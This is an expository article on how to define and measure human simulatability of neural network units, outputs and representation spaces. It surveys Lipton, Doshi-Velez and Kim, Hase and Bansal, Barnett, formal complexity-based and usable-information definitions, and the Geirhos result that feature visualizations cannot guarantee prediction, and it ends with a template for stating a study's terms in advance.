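# How to define and measure human simulatability of learned representations

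## What it means for a person to simulate a model or a representation

Human simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict what a machine-learning model, or one part of it, will do on new inputs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work, use it as a test of understanding, because someone who understands a network should be able to predict its behavior. Some researchers use the word to mean that a person can carry out the model's calculations by hand, while others mean only that a person can predict the result by any method. A model can be simulatable in one sense but not the other, so anyone who runs or judges a simulatability study has to know which ability it measured.

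A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through many layers of arithmetic. Between layers, the photograph is represented as lists of numbers. Each list is called a *learned representation* because what its numbers encode was determined by training rather than by a programmer. A *unit* is one measurable element of a representation, such as a single neuron or a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image). Its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input. A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers believe a unit or a direction (a weighted mixture of units) responds to. Because many units respond to several unrelated things, researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which re-expresses the activations as many numbers called latents, only a few of which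 are active at once. They hope that each latent will have one meaning. An SAE latent also counts as a unit.

*Zoom In*, an essay on the insides of image-recognition networks, describes how a network builds up a dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. In an invented example, a unit that responds to dog faces might have activations of 9 on a spaniel facing the camera, 6 on the same spaniel in profile, 1 on a cat and 0 on a bicycle. A person studies these four photographs and must then predict the unit's response to a fifth, of a wolf. This could mean estimating the activation to within some margin, saying whether the wolf or a teddy bear will produce the higher value, or saying how the value will change if someone paints over the wolf's snout. It could also mean calculating the activation from the wolf's pixels and the network's weights. Anyone with a guess about dog faces can attempt the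 first three tasks, but nobody will finish the calculation by hand, because it can take millions of multiplications for one photograph.

The *explanation* is whatever the person is shown before making predictions, such as a few images, a sentence or a table of weights. Simulatability therefore depends on the person, the explanation and the time available, as well as the network. The same unit may become easier to predict if the person sees forty photographs instead of four.

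### Carrying out the calculation

The stricter sense comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton defined a model as simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He treated simulatability as transparency of the entire model, and distinguished it from decomposability, which is transparency of the model's parts, and algorithmic transparency, which applies to the training procedure. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude.

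Models with a reputation for clarity can fall short of this standard. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer) can be harder to work through than a compact neural network. For this reason, Lipton does not consider linear models, rule lists or decision trees intrinsically interpretable.

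Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, kept the requirement that the intended audience be able to simulate the whole decision process internally and reason about it, for an arbitrary input. They called this a very strong constraint that a model can generally meet only when it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of models meant to be readable, still uses this sense, describing a simulatable model as one that a person can inspect all at once and whose output they can calculate. The benchmark enforces this by capping the depth of decision trees and searching for short formulas, so it limits the models' structure instead of testing whether people can simulate them.

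Lipton's simulatability barely applies to a unit described as responding to dog faces. That description falls under decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Researchers who speak of simulating a unit are testing something close to decomposability, and they add a prediction task to check whether the explanation is accurate.

### Forecasting the result

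In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) no longer require the person to work through the model's calculation. They count a method as interpretable when its users can "correctly and efficiently predict" what it will produce. Later writers often repeat a paraphrase from *Interpretability*, a chapter of Molnar's online textbook, in which the person must "consistently predict the model's result". This paraphrase omits efficiency. Under the original wording, an answer that takes an hour is worse than the same answer in a minute, so a study has to record time as well as accuracy.

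In their own pilot study, accuracy and speed were highest under different conditions. An algorithm picked typical images of each group, called prototypes, and images that the prototypes did not cover well, called criticisms. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal (red fox and kit fox, for example) and asked participants which group a new image belonged to. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides of the same title, reproduces the results. Participants averaged 87.5 per cent with prototypes and criticisms, 75 per cent with prototypes only, 56 per cent with all the raw images and 55 per cent with a random sample. But they were fastest with prototypes only, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 when criticisms were added. Only four people took part, and the standard deviations ran from 20 to 41 points, so the ranking is only suggestive. Answers were also scored against the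 image's true group, so a participant who already knew foxes could score well without learning anything about the method.

A person who can execute a model can also forecast its output, given the weights and enough time, because executing the model yields the answer. The reverse is often false. Most people can forecast that a good classifier will answer "dog" to a clear photograph of a spaniel, but they could not do the arithmetic. Published work sometimes conflates the two abilities. *Proto-lm* (2023), on a language model with built-in prototypes, defines simulatability as a person's capacity to replicate the model's decision-making process, but reports the percentage of outputs that annotators reproduced. That percentage does not distinguish annotators who replicated the process from those who reached the same output in a different way.

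### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned forecasting into experimental tasks and placed them within three levels of evaluation. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing a particular disease, and measures whether the explanation improves their work. Explanations written by people are an important baseline at this level. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that researchers can recruit more participants, including lay people, for less money. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher instead optimises a formal proxy for interpretability, such as sparsity, preferably one that earlier human studies have validated. Simulation tasks are human-grounded. They let a researcher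 grade an explanation without specifying its eventual use, but a high score does not guarantee better diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the link between simplified tasks and real ones as an open problem.

In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Asking for the model's output even when it is wrong fixes the problem in the fox study. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a bird classifier. It counted a response as successful when the participant chose the same class as the model, and scored choosing the true class separately. A participant can identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model will misclassify it.

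*Counterfactual simulation* starts from a known case. In the original version the person sees an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say what to change in the input to obtain some other, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the task. They made the edit themselves and asked people what the model would do with the edited input, because collecting creative edits from participants does not scale. Recent work follows them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the task as two phases:

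$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\mathrm{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\mathrm{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\mathrm{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

Here $P$ is the predictor, $x$ the original input, $y$ the model's answer to it, $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$ the altered input and $e$ the explanation. Each $\hat{y}_{\mathrm{cf}}$ is a guess at the model's answer to the altered input, the first made without the explanation and the second with it.

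The two versions of the counterfactual task differ in difficulty. For example, a decision tree for loan applications might be ten questions deep, with about a thousand possible endings. A person can predict the tree's decision on an edited application by following ten questions. But to work out what a rejected applicant should change, the person has to search the endings for an approval that the applicant could reach. The applicant cares about the second task, and a good score on the first does not show that anyone can do it.

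Forward and counterfactual tests can also give different results. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 responses from 32 trained undergraduates about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for predicting income. Explanations that pointed to a similar prototype case raised accuracy in the counterfactual task by 9.5 percentage points (±8.6 at 95 per cent confidence). In the forward task, they lowered accuracy by 2.6 points (±9.6). The two ranges overlap, so the results suggest a difference between the tasks but don't establish one. Still, a researcher who ran only the forward task would have found no clear effect and missed the improvement in the counterfactual task.

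These studies also distinguish two quantities that are often both called simulatability. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, so the term describes the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) instead uses it for a property of the explanation, the degree to which it helps a simulator, human or program, to predict the outputs. In the forward task, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted 69.7 per cent of outputs before seeing any explanation. This accuracy is the *no-explanation baseline*, and the *gain* is how much an explanation improves on it. The gain may be very small if the model is already very predictable.

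### Models that outperform people

In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Barnett objects to Lipton's definition of simulatability. A person who can step through a model's procedure in reasonable time and reach the same decision can match the model, so a simulatable model would have to be at human level or below. Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that chooses a move by trying out many possible continuations and recording which moves tend to win. The algorithm is short and people understand it well, but nobody could run a strong version in their head during a game, so it counts as uninterpretable by Lipton's test.

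Barnett's solution was to divide simulatability into two kinds. *Decision simulatability* keeps Lipton's requirement that a person can step through what the algorithm does and arrive at the same output for any input. *Theory simulatability* requires less speed but more understanding. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, loses all access to it, and must then be able to run it with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search meets this standard because a person can remember the procedure, but an ordinary neural network does not, because hours of studying its weight matrices leave a person with nothing they could use without them.

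A simulatable model could still outperform humans, because people who make that claim are comparing the model with humans who lack it. The objection instead compares it with a person who already has the model and executes it without error. A machine could be far better than people at finding a rule that anybody can follow. A reader's reply to *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* argues that training might discover a radically simple way to model the data that people had missed, and that the result would be both superhuman and simulatable. The same reader granted that deep learning does not work like that.

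Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model is a list of seven if-then rules learned from the records of 12,586 patients. Practitioners without technical training can follow it quickly, which shows that a model learned from thousands of records can be simple enough for a person to run in their head. Its accuracy was competitive, but this doesn't prove that a model this simple can beat doctors.

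The objection still applies to models whose strength comes from the amount of calculation they do, such as tree search. In a related remark, Lipton said that some arguments against black-box models would rule out any model able to match or surpass people on complex tasks. Asking a person to forecast a model's behavior instead of executing its computation only partly answers the objection. Someone who could forecast every move of a stronger chess program, in the time allowed for a move, could play as well as the program by making those moves. But most questions worth asking are easier. A poor player might still forecast that the program will win, which of two moves it will choose, or that one of its units will activate when a king is exposed.

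Theory simulatability also drew objections in the replies to Barnett. A person with unlimited paper and time can execute any program, so one reply proposed compressibility as the real distinction. Another noted that a large decision tree fails just as a network does, because nobody remembers all its questions. Some argued that every network would pass, because a person who knew the training data and the starting weights could retrain it from scratch. Barnett answered that this would show the training procedure to be transparent, whereas the goal is to understand the trained model. Barnett also conceded that the definition was imprecise and that "practically simulatable" might be a better phrase. The useful part of the proposal is the removal of the source, because a study that lets people consult the explanation while they answer measures something different from one that takes it away first.

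### An output, a unit and a space

Lipton and Barnett wrote about simulating whole models. In research on learned representations, people may also simulate the activation of a single unit or the layout of an entire representation space, where each input is a point and inputs that the network encodes similarly lie close together. Given a photograph of a husky, a person might predict whether the network will label it "husky", whether the dog-face unit's activation will be high, or which of two other photographs lies nearer to it in the space. A person can do well on any one of these tasks and badly on the others.

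A person who can predict when one unit activates may still be unable to predict the model's output. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part activates on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Predicting activations is relevant only to the first condition. For the second, Freiesleben reviews network dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues that compares the image region where a channel is most active with the region that annotators marked as, say, an aeroplane. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Someone could therefore predict one of the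 37 units perfectly and remain unsure whether the network will answer "airplane". The small effects may mean that other units compensate for the missing one, which is another reason not to infer the output from a single unit.

The matches were also loose. Bau and colleagues scored them by dividing the area where the two regions overlap by the total area they cover, and a unit needed a score of only 0.04 to count as a detector. Even the best examples reached only about 0.3. Knowing the concept that a unit "detects" may therefore be a poor guide to the unit's own activation. Some units also seem to detect several things. Freiesleben discusses one for which images generated to activate it as strongly as possible seem to show cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. A person who had seen only the cat images would have no basis for predicting the unit's response to a car.

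Being able to predict individual units does not guarantee that a person can predict the output either. Suppose an output depends on 100 units and a person is right about each of them 95 per cent of the time, independently. The chance of being right about all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. The person might do much better than this on the final label, because outputs can tolerate small errors, but that has to be tested directly. The essay *Curve Detectors* describes the hope of completely reverse engineering neural networks as dependent on two conditions, that every neuron is meaningful and that the connections between neurons form meaningful circuits. Success at predicting units bears on the first condition but does not test the second.

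Predicting a network's outputs well does not show that a person can simulate its units, either. Freiesleben notes that a network may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A person who believes that this network relies on the animal's face will predict its labels quite well on typical photographs, but will be wrong about the units on which those labels depend. The error will show only on atypical photographs, such as one of a husky in snow.

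For the space, a little geometry settles the matter. Let $z(x)$ be the list of activations for input $x$, and let $Q$ be a rotation of the space. Rotation preserves every distance:

$$\lVert Qz(x) - Qz(x') \rVert = \lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert$$

Rotating a representation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so a person who can say which photographs lie close together will do exactly as well after the rotation as before. But each new unit is a mixture of the old ones. Freiesleben reports that when Bau and colleagues tried such a rotation, the match between channels and human concepts fell. A person may therefore be able to predict distances in a space without being able to predict how its individual units respond. The reverse is also possible, since a person may know that one unit responds to dog faces and another to grass, but not how much each contributes to distance. If the grass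 unit varies more, a spaniel on a lawn can lie nearer to a cat on a lawn than to a spaniel on a sofa. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) applied this kind of test to the whole representation in models that generate data and so have no single label to predict.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and trust

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and an explanation can support good predictions without it. Barnett's post describes networks that Wu and colleagues trained so that a short decision tree could imitate them. The network and tree agreed on about 85 to 90 per cent of test examples. A person who follows the tree without error will predict the network's output correctly that often, but the network may not use the same procedure, and nothing in the tree shows where the two disagree. Some researchers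 nevertheless use prediction to measure faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores a model's explanations of itself by how much they improve predictions on altered inputs. How informative this score is depends on which inputs are chosen, because a wrong explanation scores as well as a right one on inputs where both lead to the same prediction.

*Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A convincing explanation also doesn't necessarily help people predict what a model will do. Hase and Bansal found no sign that participants' ratings of explanations predicted how useful those explanations were in the counterfactual task.

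Lipton observed that *trust* can mean confidence that a model performs well, a feeling of ease with it, or willingness to hand over control. A person who learns to predict a model well may trust it less in all three senses, for example if they can foresee which patients it will misdiagnose.

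## Writing the definition down, and why no formal version has been accepted

One way to keep track of everything that simulatability depends on is to write it as an average score:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,s\big(h(x;E,T),\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

The target $f$ is whatever the person must predict, such as a unit's activation or the network's label, and $f(x)$ is its true value on the test input $x$. The person $h$ comes from a population $\mathcal{P}$, and $h(x;E,T)$ is the person's answer after seeing the explanation $E$, given within the time limit $T$. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ determines which test inputs can appear and how often. The scoring rule $s$ compares the answer with the true value and returns a number, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expectations $\mathbb{E}$ average the score over test inputs and people.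 The same formula with an empty $E$ gives the no-explanation baseline, and the gain is the score with the explanation minus this baseline. In a two-alternative forced choice, where the person picks one of two options, $x$ is a pair of inputs and $f(x)$ is the correct pick.

Changing any one of the six choices can ruin a good score. The invented dog-face unit from earlier is most active for a dog facing the camera, less active for one in profile and inactive for a bicycle. English-speaking adults read the sentence "this unit responds to dogs", then see photographs of a dog facing the camera and a bicycle and have ten seconds to pick the one with the higher activation. Nearly everyone will be right. Each later row of the table changes one choice and keeps the other five. The scores are also invented.

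| Choice changed | New setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | As described above | 98% |
| Target $f$ | Which photograph the network labels with more confidence | 50% |
| Population $\mathcal{P}$ | Adults who cannot read English | 50% |
| Explanation $E$ | A printout of the unit's weights | 50% |
| Time $T$ | A tenth of a second to look and answer | 50% |
| Test inputs $\mathcal{D}$ | A dog facing the camera next to a dog in profile | 50% |
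| Scoring rule $s$ | Estimate each activation to within 1 | About 0% |

Every row uses the same network. The last score is the lowest because nobody told the participants the activations' scale, and guessing no longer earns half marks.

The average over people can also mislead. A score of 75 per cent could mean that everyone is right three-quarters of the time, or that half the people are always right and the rest are guessing. A study should therefore report the spread across people as well as the mean.

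### Definitions that leave the person out

Most attempts at a formal definition drop some of these terms so that a computer can calculate the result. The simplest is a limit on size, such as a maximum number of non-zero weights or a maximum tree depth. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses such limits because it compares sixteen methods on 216 datasets, and human judgements of interpretability are subjective. But it finds no consistent way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model, since weights and tree nodes have no common unit, so it compares the methods mainly by predictive performance.

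Even a single decision tree's size can be measured in more than one way. Lipton observed that the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from the root to an answer, and suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the work needed per prediction. A patient person could follow a very deep tree for any one input without having an overview of the whole tree.

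Sparsity, the use of only a few weights or concepts at a time, has a similar problem. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) examined Steerling-8B, a language model that represents text partly through about 33,000 labelled concepts. Its next-word predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, or 1.5 per cent. They acknowledge that 500 concepts are still hard for a person to inspect or combine, but the model's predictions got worse when they kept only the 16 most active. They also reject sparsity as a universal requirement because it helps only in some domains. A size limit also doesn't ensure that the remaining parts mean anything to a person. If a unit has only three inputs but those inputs are unintelligible, nobody will be able to say when it activates.

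A more sophisticated approach measures how hard it is to answer questions about a model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared classes of models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. For a given question, they call one class of models *strictly more c-interpretable* than another if answering the question for the first belongs to an easier complexity class than answering it for the second. A complexity class groups problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Polynomial time, the easy class here, means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For the other complexity classes in the table below, researchers know no polynomial-time method and widely believe none exists.

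Suppose the model approves or rejects loans. The *minimum change* question is whether altering at most $k$ of an applicant's answers would reverse the decision. The *minimum sufficient reason* question is whether some $k$ of the answers settle the decision whatever the others are. *Checking a reason* means testing whether one proposed set of answers settles it. *Counting completions* means counting the possible applicants who share certain answers and would get a loan.

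| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons (linear models) | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks are never easier than the other two, which agrees with their reputation. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the task. To find the shortest sufficient reason in a linear model, one can rank the answers by how strongly they push towards the decision and check whether the top $k$ are enough. No such shortcut is known for trees. Counting is easy for a tree because one can add up the totals branch by branch, whereas a linear model requires counting all the combinations of weights that pass a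 threshold. Some of these differences are fragile. Counting for linear models becomes easy if the weights are whole numbers of modest size, and an efficient method can approximate the count in any case.

Barceló and colleagues also proved that 6-layer networks are strictly more c-interpretable than 36-layer ones for the minimum change question, assuming a standard kind of conjecture and limited precision for the weights. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) continues this work with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models.

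The minimum change question closely resembles the original version of counterfactual simulation, in which the person must say what to alter to get a different output. For forward simulation, though, the framework can't separate the three classes, because running a model on one input takes polynomial time in all of them. It therefore rates a decision tree the same as a network that needs millions of multiplications. Polynomial time is a reasonable standard for a computer, but a polynomial-time computation can be far too long for a person to do by hand. The analysis also concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it can't rank two particular trees. Barceló and colleagues do not present c-interpretability as the definitive notion, and they concede that its results depend on the choice of questions.

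### Definitions with an observer in them

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the observer's limits into the mathematics. Their motivating example is an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's information theory, the coded message can be as informative about the sender's plans as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decode it. For anyone else it is gibberish. Xu and colleagues therefore allow the observer only a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules. The observer's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the set can achieve:

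$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log g[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $g[x](y)$ is the probability that the rule $g$ assigns to the actual outcome $y$ when given $x$. The penalty is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. $\varnothing$ stands for no input, so the *usable information* $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is how much $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ equals Shannon mutual information.

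To apply this to simulatability, let $\mathcal{V}$ be the rules a person could use and $Y$ the unit's activation. The person sees the test photograph both with and without the explanation, so the difference in their uncertainty about $Y$ measures what the explanation adds to the photograph. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a conditional measure of this kind. If a unit is active on half of the photographs and people can only guess which, their uncertainty is 1 bit. If, after reading a description, they are right 90 per cent of the time and state 90 per cent confidence, their uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the description adds 0.53 bits.

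Processing a message can also increase its usable information, because decoding the message lets a limited observer predict more from it. In Shannon's theory, processing can never add information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes the corresponding point about representations, which may contain much information about a label in a form too tangled for a given predictor to use. A sparse autoencoder could therefore make a representation easier for people to predict without adding any Shannon information to it.

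Of the formal candidates, this one is closest to the gain as people actually measure it, but it differs in two ways. First, the infimum picks out the best rule in the set, which real people may never find. Second, Xu and colleagues require every observer to be able to ignore what they see, which ensures that usable information is never negative, but real people can't always disregard a misleading explanation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can be negative for an individual case, but its average still can't be, so the measure can't represent an explanation that lowers people's scores overall. There is also a practical obstacle, because Xu and colleagues can estimate usable information from data, with guarantees on the error, when they know how complex $\mathcal{V}$ is, but nobody has a list of the rules that a person can apply to a photograph in ten seconds.

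Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, begin with the person's vocabulary instead. A doctor and a patient need different concepts, since "intraepithelial" may be essential to one and meaningless to the other. Imagine that a person has a set of knobs, each controlling one concept they understand, such as the size or colour of an object, and can watch the machine's variables as they turn them. If the size knob moves one variable in a consistent way, the person can call that variable "size". Marconato and colleagues define a representation as *aligned* if this naming game works, which requires two conditions:

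- Each machine variable depends on only one of the person's concepts, so that turning the other knobs leaves it unchanged.
- As the person turns that concept's knob up, the variable moves in a single direction on average.

The first condition is equivalent to *disentanglement*, a common goal in representation learning, and Marconato and colleagues show that it is not sufficient. For example, a variable might depend on size alone but take the value 4 for tiny objects, 9 for small ones, 1 for medium ones and 7 for large ones. A person who knew these four values still couldn't predict the value for the next size up.

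If a variable is aligned with size, someone who knows this can predict which of two objects will give it the higher value, apart from noise. They may not know how much higher, because the second condition allows any rising curve, including one that barely moves and then jumps. Alignment also rules out *concept leakage*, in which a variable carries information about a concept it isn't meant to encode. Researchers have trained variables to encode the shape and size of a small figure, and found that a classifier could use them to predict the figure's position. A person who took such a variable to mean "size" would be surprised when it changed as the figure moved.

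The definition runs into trouble when one idea is spread over several variables, as when a network stores a position as a distance and an angle. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues match groups of variables with groups of concepts, and require the mapping between them to be invertible and "simulatable". They do not define "simulatable", but say that it depends on the person's knowledge and cognitive limits, and that user studies can assess it in practice. Rotating and rescaling the coordinates of a position would qualify, but some invertible ways of warping space might be very hard to follow. Alignment therefore relies on simulatability, the notion it might have helped to define. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for the user's grasp of a representation makes a uniquely accepted definition hard to provide.

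The Standard Interpretable Model is a newer and more ambitious attempt to deal with this. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability relative to a *target entity*, which could be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI. They work out the theory for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited capacity for computation, and adopt three premises:

- The model and the user must agree on what each concept means.
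- The model's output must depend only on concepts they share.
- The model must combine those concepts in a way that the user can reason about.

Each premise becomes a *symmetry*, a rule about what must stay the same, or move in the same direction, when something else changes. Simulatability falls under the third. If the user can reason about linear functions, for example, the model's output $f$ as a function of a concept $c$ must satisfy

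$$f(c)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(c+\delta)+f(c-\delta)\big)$$

for every step $\delta$. A straight line passes this test. The function $c^2$ fails, because averaging its values on either side of $c$ gives $c^2+\delta^2$.

Barbiero and colleagues use this framework to separate formal properties from choices that depend on the user. Choosing the premises and deciding how to present the results may call for user studies. Once the premises are fixed, whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical question that doesn't require participants. Barbiero and colleagues compare this to geometry, where different postulates lead to different but internally consistent theories.

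The separation helps, but the difficulty is now in choosing the premises. Barbiero and colleagues trained language models in which a linear layer with about 1.2 million weights connects 623 concepts to a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, or pieces of text. They count these models as satisfying the third symmetry by design, because the layer is linear. Nobody could weigh 623 concepts in their head to predict even one token, so a model can pass the formal test and fail a test with people. One could add a premise that limits the number of concepts, but the theory does not supply the limit. Conversely, Barbiero and colleagues list sparse autoencoders as satisfying none of the three symmetries, partly because training does not tie their latents to human concepts, yet people might still be able to predict many of those latents.

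### Why seeing the maximum is not enough

A *feature visualization* is an artificial image that an algorithm has optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Researchers have often used such images to explain what a unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that these images cannot guarantee good predictions, however clever the observer is. In the general formula, they fixed $E$ and considered the worst case over everything else.

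In this formalization, a unit is a function $f$ that maps an image to an activation between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of the images with the lowest and highest activations, together with those activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. An observer is any procedure that uses this explanation to predict the unit's activation for every other image. The observer may also know what family of functions the unit belongs to, such as neural networks. It has unlimited time and memory, so the result covers people as well as machines.

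An observer who understands nothing about the unit can still answer with the midpoint of $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ every time and never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that, for many families of functions, no observer can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof needs only two functions. Let $x$ be the proportion of a dog's face that is visible in a picture, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

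$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x)$$

The first unit is silent until half the face is visible and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises at once, reaches 1 when half the face is visible and stays there. Both have an activation of 0 when no face is visible and 1 when the whole face is, so an observer can receive exactly the same explanation for both. (Each unit is flat over part of its range, so its extreme image is not unique, but a very slight tilt would fix that and barely change the argument.)

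The observer now sees a dog with half its face hidden. The correct activation is 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second. The observer has the same information in both cases, so they must give the same answer, $a$. The two errors are $a$ and $1-a$, which add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. The observer's worst error is therefore no better than if they always answered 0.5, the midpoint of the range.

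The observer still does badly if they only have to say whether an activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. For the first unit, the right answer is "maximum" when more than three-quarters of the face is visible; for the second, when more than a quarter is. The right answers therefore differ when between a quarter and three-quarters of the face is visible. If the visible fraction is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this happens in half of the test pictures, so an observer who gives the first unit's right answers for the second will score 50 per cent.

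Geirhos and colleagues proved versions of this result for functions in general, neural networks, piecewise linear functions, and functions that only rise or only fall. The result holds for networks because a large enough network can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the bound on the size of the error is weaker, but the observer still can't reliably tell high activation from low. The observer can predict activations reliably only with strong prior knowledge, for instance that the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input. If the observer knows a strict enough limit on how fast the activation can change, they can sometimes tell high from low. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the result also extends to real photographs that strongly activate a unit, since two simple functions can share their top five or ten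 images but differ nearby.

Experiments have nevertheless found that people shown feature visualizations can predict units better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues discuss one by Borowski and colleagues, in which participants saw two photographs, one with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low activation, and had to say which activated the unit strongly. For the two dog units, such a test would use only pictures in which the face is almost fully visible or almost fully hidden. The units agree on those pictures, so the same observer can be right about both.

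Good scores on harder test pictures would not necessarily contradict the theorem either. The theorem establishes that every observer will fail on some function in the family, but not how often such functions occur in trained networks. Units in the networks people study may mostly behave as humans guess. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, and they built a deceptive unit inside a real image network, but they leave open how often ordinary training produces one. Until that is known, a good score is evidence about the units in the study and others chosen in the same way, for test images of the same kind. It does not justify trusting a unit just because it has a clear visualization.

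### Whether one definition is possible

In 2016, Lipton wrote that interpretability had no formal technical meaning. Ten years later, Barbiero and colleagues still describe what makes a model interpretable as an open question. The lack of agreement has several causes, some more serious than others.

The vagueness of Lipton's "reasonable time" is the least serious problem, because a study can set $T$ to one minute. Lipton thought people could disagree by three orders of magnitude, which is the difference between a minute and about 17 hours. That range is far too wide for a definition.

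Another cause is that simulatability is a relation between a model and a person, so definitions based on the model's size and complexity are incomplete. An exact definition is still possible. The boiling point of water depends on the pressure but is definite once the pressure is stated, and $S$ likewise has a definite value once all six terms are fixed, even if a study can only estimate it from a sample. Xu and colleagues' set $\mathcal{V}$ and Barbiero and colleagues' target entity apply the same idea by making the observer an explicit part of the definition.

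A deeper problem is that people use explanations for different purposes. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, while an auditor may want to know how many people like the applicant the model would approve. Barceló and colleagues' results show that the ranking of models can depend on the question, even when every term is exact. Trees rank above linear models for counting but below them for finding the shortest reason. Fixing the terms therefore gives many exact definitions, and mathematics alone can't determine which one to use. Lipton's account of interpretability suggests that this problem may be permanent. He argued that people want interpretability when they care about something they have failed to put into the model's formal objective, such as ethics or legality in hiring. If they could write down exactly what they wanted, they could often train or test for it directly.

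Researchers also have too little evidence that the formal substitutes predict human performance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports more than 700,000 training runs but no test with people. Barceló and colleagues checked their definition against the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Lipton disputes that belief, so agreement with it is weak support. If several studies found that an easily computed measure predicted human scores for some population and task, researchers could use it as a substitute within those limits.

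So a single definition that ranks all models for all purposes seems out of reach, but each study should still define the term, because reporting only that a unit "is simulatable" leaves out most of the claim.

### What a study should state before it collects data

The researcher should fix the terms in advance, because it is easy to raise a score afterwards by dropping difficult test inputs or switching to a more lenient scoring rule. A study of units also needs a rule for choosing them, since the formula describes one target at a time and a researcher could pick the units that look clearest. The following wording covers the six terms and the baseline:

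> People from [population] will study [explanation] for [time], and [may / may not] look at it while answering. They will predict [target] for [number] units chosen by [rule]. We will draw test inputs from [source] by [sampling method], and participants will have [time] for each question. The score will be [scoring rule], averaged over people, units and inputs. We will compare it with the score of [the same / different] people answering the same questions without the explanation. The smallest gain that would matter for [intended use] is [amount].

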